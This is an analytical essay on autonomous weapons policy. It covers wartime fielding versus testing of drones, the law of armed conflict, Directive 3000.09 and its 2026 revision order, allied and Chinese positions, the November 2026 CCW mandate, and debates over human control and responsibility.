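Those who want to field weapons early have a strong argument in wartime. Suppose an army can either launch 10,000 drones a month now with a hit rate of 30 percent, or test and improve them for a year and then launch the same number each month with a hit rate of 60 percent. The early drones will have made 36,000 hits before the tested ones arrive, and the tested ones will need another year to catch up. If the army improves the early drones from experience, the tested ones may never catch up. The enemy may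 also change its jamming during the year of testing, which would make the test results out of date.

But that calculation includes only hits. If one early drone in 100 also strikes a civilian vehicle, the army will strike 1,200 civilian vehicles during the year it saved. Soldiers may accept an unreliable weapon because having none is worse, but the people in those vehicles gain nothing from its early use.

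Ukraine's experience supports fielding some functions early. Its manufacturers change drone software every few weeks, often in response to new jamming, and its defence ministry recommended guidance products after a very short trial. Guidance suits this approach because its failures have minor consequences and are easy to see. If a drone loses a truck that an operator has marked, the operator or another drone's crew usually sees the miss, and the manufacturer can have a correction ready within weeks.

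Feedback is much poorer when software selects the targets. An army that sends drones behind enemy lines without a communications link, as at Zaporizhzhia, may never learn what they hit. Its records can also be biased towards success. Ukraine gives drone units points for strikes they can confirm on video, and units can exchange these points for more drones, so they have much more reason to save footage of successful strikes than of mistakes.

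Peacetime forces cannot simply copy Ukraine's speed, because Ukrainian manufacturers learn what to correct from thousands of attacks a month. Without those attacks, peacetime forces have to learn this from realistic trials, and a small test office that covers fewer programmes will gather less information.

Independent testing can be made faster. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations, which included involving testers earlier, testing in repeated short rounds and consulting users throughout. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven, partly with five and rejected one. According to the letter from Congress, it had carried out none of them by August 2026. DOT&E also wants to merge the tests that contractors, developers and operational testers now run separately. This would save time, but it would make an outside check more important, because a manufacturer's own data would count towards the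 final verdict.

An army therefore has the most reason to rush navigation through jamming and guidance onto a target that a person has chosen, because it can field these products after a short trial and correct them from use. Haste is hardest to justify for software that chooses targets on the ground, since use in combat may never reveal its mistakes. Testers need the empty buses, the decoys and the thousands of trials before that software's first attack.

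## Rules on human control and responsibility

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the general law of armed conflict applies to them as to any other weapon. That law places duties on people and states, not on machines. When software selects the target, people must still meet those duties, and must do most of that work before launch.

### Three duties in an attack

Additional Protocol I sets rules on lawful targets, known as distinction, and on excessive civilian harm, known as proportionality. Distinction also prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. A third rule, precautions, requires everyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. The United States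 has not ratified the protocol but accepts that distinction and proportionality bind all states.

An operator who approves each engagement can apply these rules to one object at a time, but a supervisor who approves only the mission has to apply them in advance to objects nobody has seen yet.

Suppose a supervisor sends drones to attack trucks on a supply road. To respect distinction, the supervisor needs good reason to expect that the trucks the software selects will be military. In the earlier recognition example, where 5 objects in 1,000 were targets, 26 of every 100 reports were wrong at the high threshold. A supervisor who knows this can hardly claim to have verified the targets. If one object in five were a target, more than 99 percent of reports from the same software at the same threshold would be correct. The decision to approve the attack therefore depends as much on up-to-date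 knowledge of the road as on the software. The protocol sets no percentage, but it requires people to be considered civilians in case of doubt.

Proportionality is harder to judge for a whole mission. Suppose a commander expects a mission to destroy ten tanks and kill two civilians, both in a clinic beside one of the tanks. Over the whole mission, that is one death for every five tanks. Judged alone, the attack on the tank beside the clinic kills two civilians for one tank, and an operator who saw the clinic might refuse it. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that an attack's military advantage means the advantage of the attack as a whole, which gives some support to judging the mission. But the protocol also forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one, which limits the area a commander can treat as a single attack.

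The duty to call off an attack continues after launch, and a supervisor's veto is one way to fulfil it. In the queue example, a supervisor of 12 vehicles finished only 23 percent of reviews in time. An army could argue that reviewing the rest in time was not feasible. Critics could answer that the army made it infeasible by giving one person 12 vehicles, and that the duty of precaution also covers the choice of methods. No international court has ruled on this question.

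### Legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or adopts a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, reviewers need test results from the conditions in which the army plans to use it. They may also need to know how many vehicles each supervisor will watch. They could find a drone lawful when each supervisor watches four in a desert, but not when each watches 12 near a town. Their approval is useful only if it records those conditions and commanders keep to them.

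The protocol does not require states to publish their reviews, and a software update can make a review out of date. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered faster approval of weapons against drones, with legal reviews generally finished within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials who refuse a request must document their reasons and submit them to a central task force. Ten days may be enough for a jammer or a gun that resembles one already in service, but it would be very little time to examine software that selects targets on the ground, which the order does not cover.

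### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and choosing the area, the time and the type of target could be enough to meet this requirement. A Pentagon official claimed in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the directive never uses that phrase.

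The directive does not ban any autonomous weapon outright, but most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary responsible for research in the first review and the under secretary responsible for acquisition in the second.

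In the first review, officials check that the weapon will keep its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and will stop or ask for further instructions if it cannot. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, they look for trained operators, controls that are easy to understand and realistic tests against enemy countermeasures. Each review also requires a legal review, which is preliminary at first and must be complete before fielding. A weapon has to go through the whole process again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. When software changes every three weeks, someone has to judge often whether the approval still applies.

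Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets
- supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or mass attack
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

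The supervised weapons in the second and third groups may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so a sentry gun that selects people on foot would need the review. But equipment can have people inside. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would probably be exempt from the review, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft with crews aboard.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is the harder one to justify. A ship's gun that fires without waiting for approval may save the crew, whereas a gun that defends a drone boat saves only the boat. The wording also does not limit this exemption to sudden or mass attacks, so it might cover an escort that fires on any vehicle approaching a convoy of ground robots.

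The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the armed services' own legal reviews or the requirement for human judgement. Outsiders have little way to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. In 2023 a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

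### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

The memorandum does not specify what the new directive should require of a person before an attack. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a supervisor on the loop could satisfy. Its section on accountability covers free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, not targeting.

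A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked what safeguards would apply if the new version shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

No revised directive was publicly known by 2 December 2026, three months after the deadline. That day, Vincent reported on the Pentagon's deadlines for its new Autonomous Warfare Command without mentioning a revision. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it; otherwise, the 2023 text still applies. The command's planners were due to send instructions to the armed forces by 4 December. They wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers to the command if Congress did not pass a law.

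The directive's wording has also become more important because the Pentagon no longer wants suppliers to set their own limits, which leaves the law and the Pentagon's own policy as the main ones. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under the June memorandum, no company may be able to disable an AI system on which troops depend.

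### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The directive governs which weapons the Pentagon may build and field, and the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine describes how commanders choose what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new version of the doctrine in April 2026 but did not release it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report.

According to that report, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. The doctrine adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These passages, from a chapter on the future of targeting, are a forecast and do not authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and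 holds commanders responsible for obeying the law whatever tools they use. It includes new material on reducing harm to civilians.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode does both, so the second claim can be true only if the Pentagon does not count the gun's software as AI.

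### Britain and China

British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official argued that Britain's adversaries would not care about keeping a human in the loop. Other NATO countries are having similar debates. Britain's armed forces minister, Al Carns, has said the country needs to be able to take the person out of the loop when necessary, according to the Bulgarian outlet Vesti.bg, citing the Guardian.

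Britain's written policy is already looser than that requirement. It calls for human involvement appropriate to the context, and allows control to consist of setting the system's operating limits. Britain could therefore let software choose targets without rewriting the policy, so outsiders might find the change hard to detect.

The argument about adversaries is weaker than it sounds because an enemy's disregard for the law does not release Britain from its own obligations. Waiting for human approval may be a military disadvantage against such an enemy, though mainly when the targets are fast, such as missiles.

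China told the UN talks in April 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in October 2019 it called for a legally binding instrument. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, points out that China defined these weapons narrowly. The definition excluded any weapon that people could stop, and it also required indiscriminate effects, which existing law already forbids. The proposal covered only the use of such weapons, so China could have continued to develop them.

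Kania concluded that China wanted to appear to support the ban movement while it developed a wide range of autonomous weapons. Her evidence is the gap between the definition and China's projects, which is consistent with that motive but does not prove it. In 2020 she knew of no Chinese equivalent to Directive 3000.09. In March 2026 the Chinese defence ministry made a general statement in favour of human control, but this does not establish whether a person has to approve each attack.

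### The UN decision of 21 November 2026

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons at a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The experts will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to A News.

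Many governments and organisations wanted the conference to go further. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding instrument by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution in favour of negotiating an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

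The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible.

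The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most want. A majority could negotiate a stricter treaty elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties, so a new one would probably not bind the armies with the most advanced weapons. Within the convention, the same governments can weaken a protocol's text and still decline to join it.

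### Who answers for a mistaken attack

Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons leave a responsibility gap. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered who could justly be blamed if such a weapon committed an atrocity. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, the commander could not predict what it would choose, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow held that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

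Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the launch, so there is always a chain of responsibility. The Pentagon similarly told NOTUS that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software.

The reply is convincing about the decision to launch. If the Ukrainian reconstruction of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, people chose the petrol station, and they can answer for that choice whichever tank the software picked. It is less convincing for a drone sent towards a general area 100 miles away, because the people who launched it decided much less about what it would hit.

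Test results also weaken Sparrow's point about prediction. A commander who approves 100 attacks with the software from the earlier example cannot know which will be mistaken, but can expect about 26 mistakes. The commander can be held responsible for accepting that rate or, if nobody has measured the rate in similar conditions, for launching without knowing it.

Criminal liability is harder to establish. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who honestly expected the software to work may not have committed one. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but this rule does not cover software, which cannot commit a crime. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation, so the gap is mainly in individual criminal responsibility. This gap is not unique to autonomous weapons, since soldiers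 who make an honest mistake with an ordinary gun are usually not convicted either.

A chain of responsibility can also put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish described how the human closest to an automated system tends to take the blame for its failures, even when that person had little control over them. In the queue example, the officer who assigned 12 vehicles to one supervisor had more influence than the supervisor over the mistaken attacks that nobody reviewed in time.

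### Control or command

Campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" since about 2013 but have never agreed on one definition. Drawing on two earlier studies, Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that most definitions share. The people in charge need training and clear information. They need a way to intervene and enough time to understand what is happening. The weapon has to be predictable and reliable. Someone has to be accountable for it from design to retirement. The UN experts have since switched to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

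Hepworth and colleagues argue that control is the wrong standard for war because it ties the weapon to a link the enemy can jam, gives up the machine's speed, and makes little sense for a system bought for its autonomy. Their alternative, "meaningful human command", treats the machine like a subordinate officer who acts within limits set by a commander.

The table gives a plausible reading of how each standard would apply to four cases.

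| Case | Directive 3000.09 | Meaningful human control | Meaningful human command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each attack | Allowed without senior review | Met, if the operator has time and information | Met |
| Supervised gun defends a crewed ship | Allowed without senior review | Disputed, because the window is so short | Met |
| One supervisor, 12 drones hunting trucks | Allowed after senior review | Probably not met | Met, if the limits are tight enough |
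| Drone without a link hunting trucks | Allowed after senior review | Not met | Met, if the limits are tight enough |

The main disagreement, in the last two rows, is over whether a person must be able to stop a mistaken attack. Meaningful human control requires this. Under meaningful human command, it is acceptable that nobody can stop the attack, as long as the commander set suitable limits beforehand.

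Comparing a machine to a subordinate officer has a weakness, which Hepworth and colleagues partly acknowledge. They say that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative apply only in some situations. An army can delegate to a lieutenant partly because the lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order and stand trial for a crime. A machine can do neither, so its commander keeps all the responsibility and knows less about each attack than the lieutenant would have.

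### Rules set beforehand or judgement at the moment of attack

David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has proposed a way to make such limits more precise. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from combatants or judge proportionality. According to Vesti.bg, he told the Guardian in 2026 that he had changed his mind because war had become faster and generative AI had appeared.

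Omand breaks the decision to attack down into six variables. A drone operator, for example, weighs whether the target is legitimate, whether the drone has identified it correctly and whether civilians would die. Before each mission, a person would set each variable's weight and enter facts such as the expected share of civilians near the target. The drone would then attack by itself, with the person on the loop. Omand thinks this could work better than human decisions when they must be made within seconds, and that relying on people in those cases would probably harm more civilians.

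Omand's scheme would partly address the responsibility problem by recording the priorities a commander set, which an investigator could examine after a mistake. But if the variables simply add up to one score, a target's high value could outweigh serious doubt about what it is. The law allows weighing for proportionality but not for distinction, so correct identification would have to be a condition that no other variable can outweigh. The drone would also rely on recognition software, which makes errors. Vesti.bg reports no trial of the scheme and mentions that Omand advises an investment firm and has held senior posts in defence companies.

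Chris Cole, the director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, called Omand's position absurd and dangerous. He said that AI only processes data and cannot distinguish civilians from combatants or weigh a life against a military advantage. His claim about distinguishing civilians is too broad, since software can recognise an air-defence radar, which civilians do not operate. His objection is much stronger when the targets are people, whom Omand includes among the possible targets.

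Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader who authorised fire on the wrong position in 2009, argues for human judgement at the moment of attack. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A figure at a window may be hanging up laundry or preparing to shoot. Soldiers infer intent from behaviour and context, whereas software compares pixels with learned patterns. Ramos does not think more data will solve this, because the enemy hides among civilians and uses deception.

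Ramos's own case shows that soldiers misread such scenes too, so it cannot prove that people judge them better. It is better evidence about responsibility, because Ramos told his commander as soon as he heard of the mistake that the decision and the responsibility were his. If a drone with a human on the loop had made the same mistake, its supervisor might only have been able to report that the time to intervene had run out before the review was finished.

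Ramos accepts autonomy where few things could be mistaken for a target, so he and Omand disagree mainly about fast attacks on people on the ground. A trial could narrow that disagreement by showing trained soldiers and Omand's software the same scenes, including the child by the road, with the same time limit, and comparing how many mistakes each makes.
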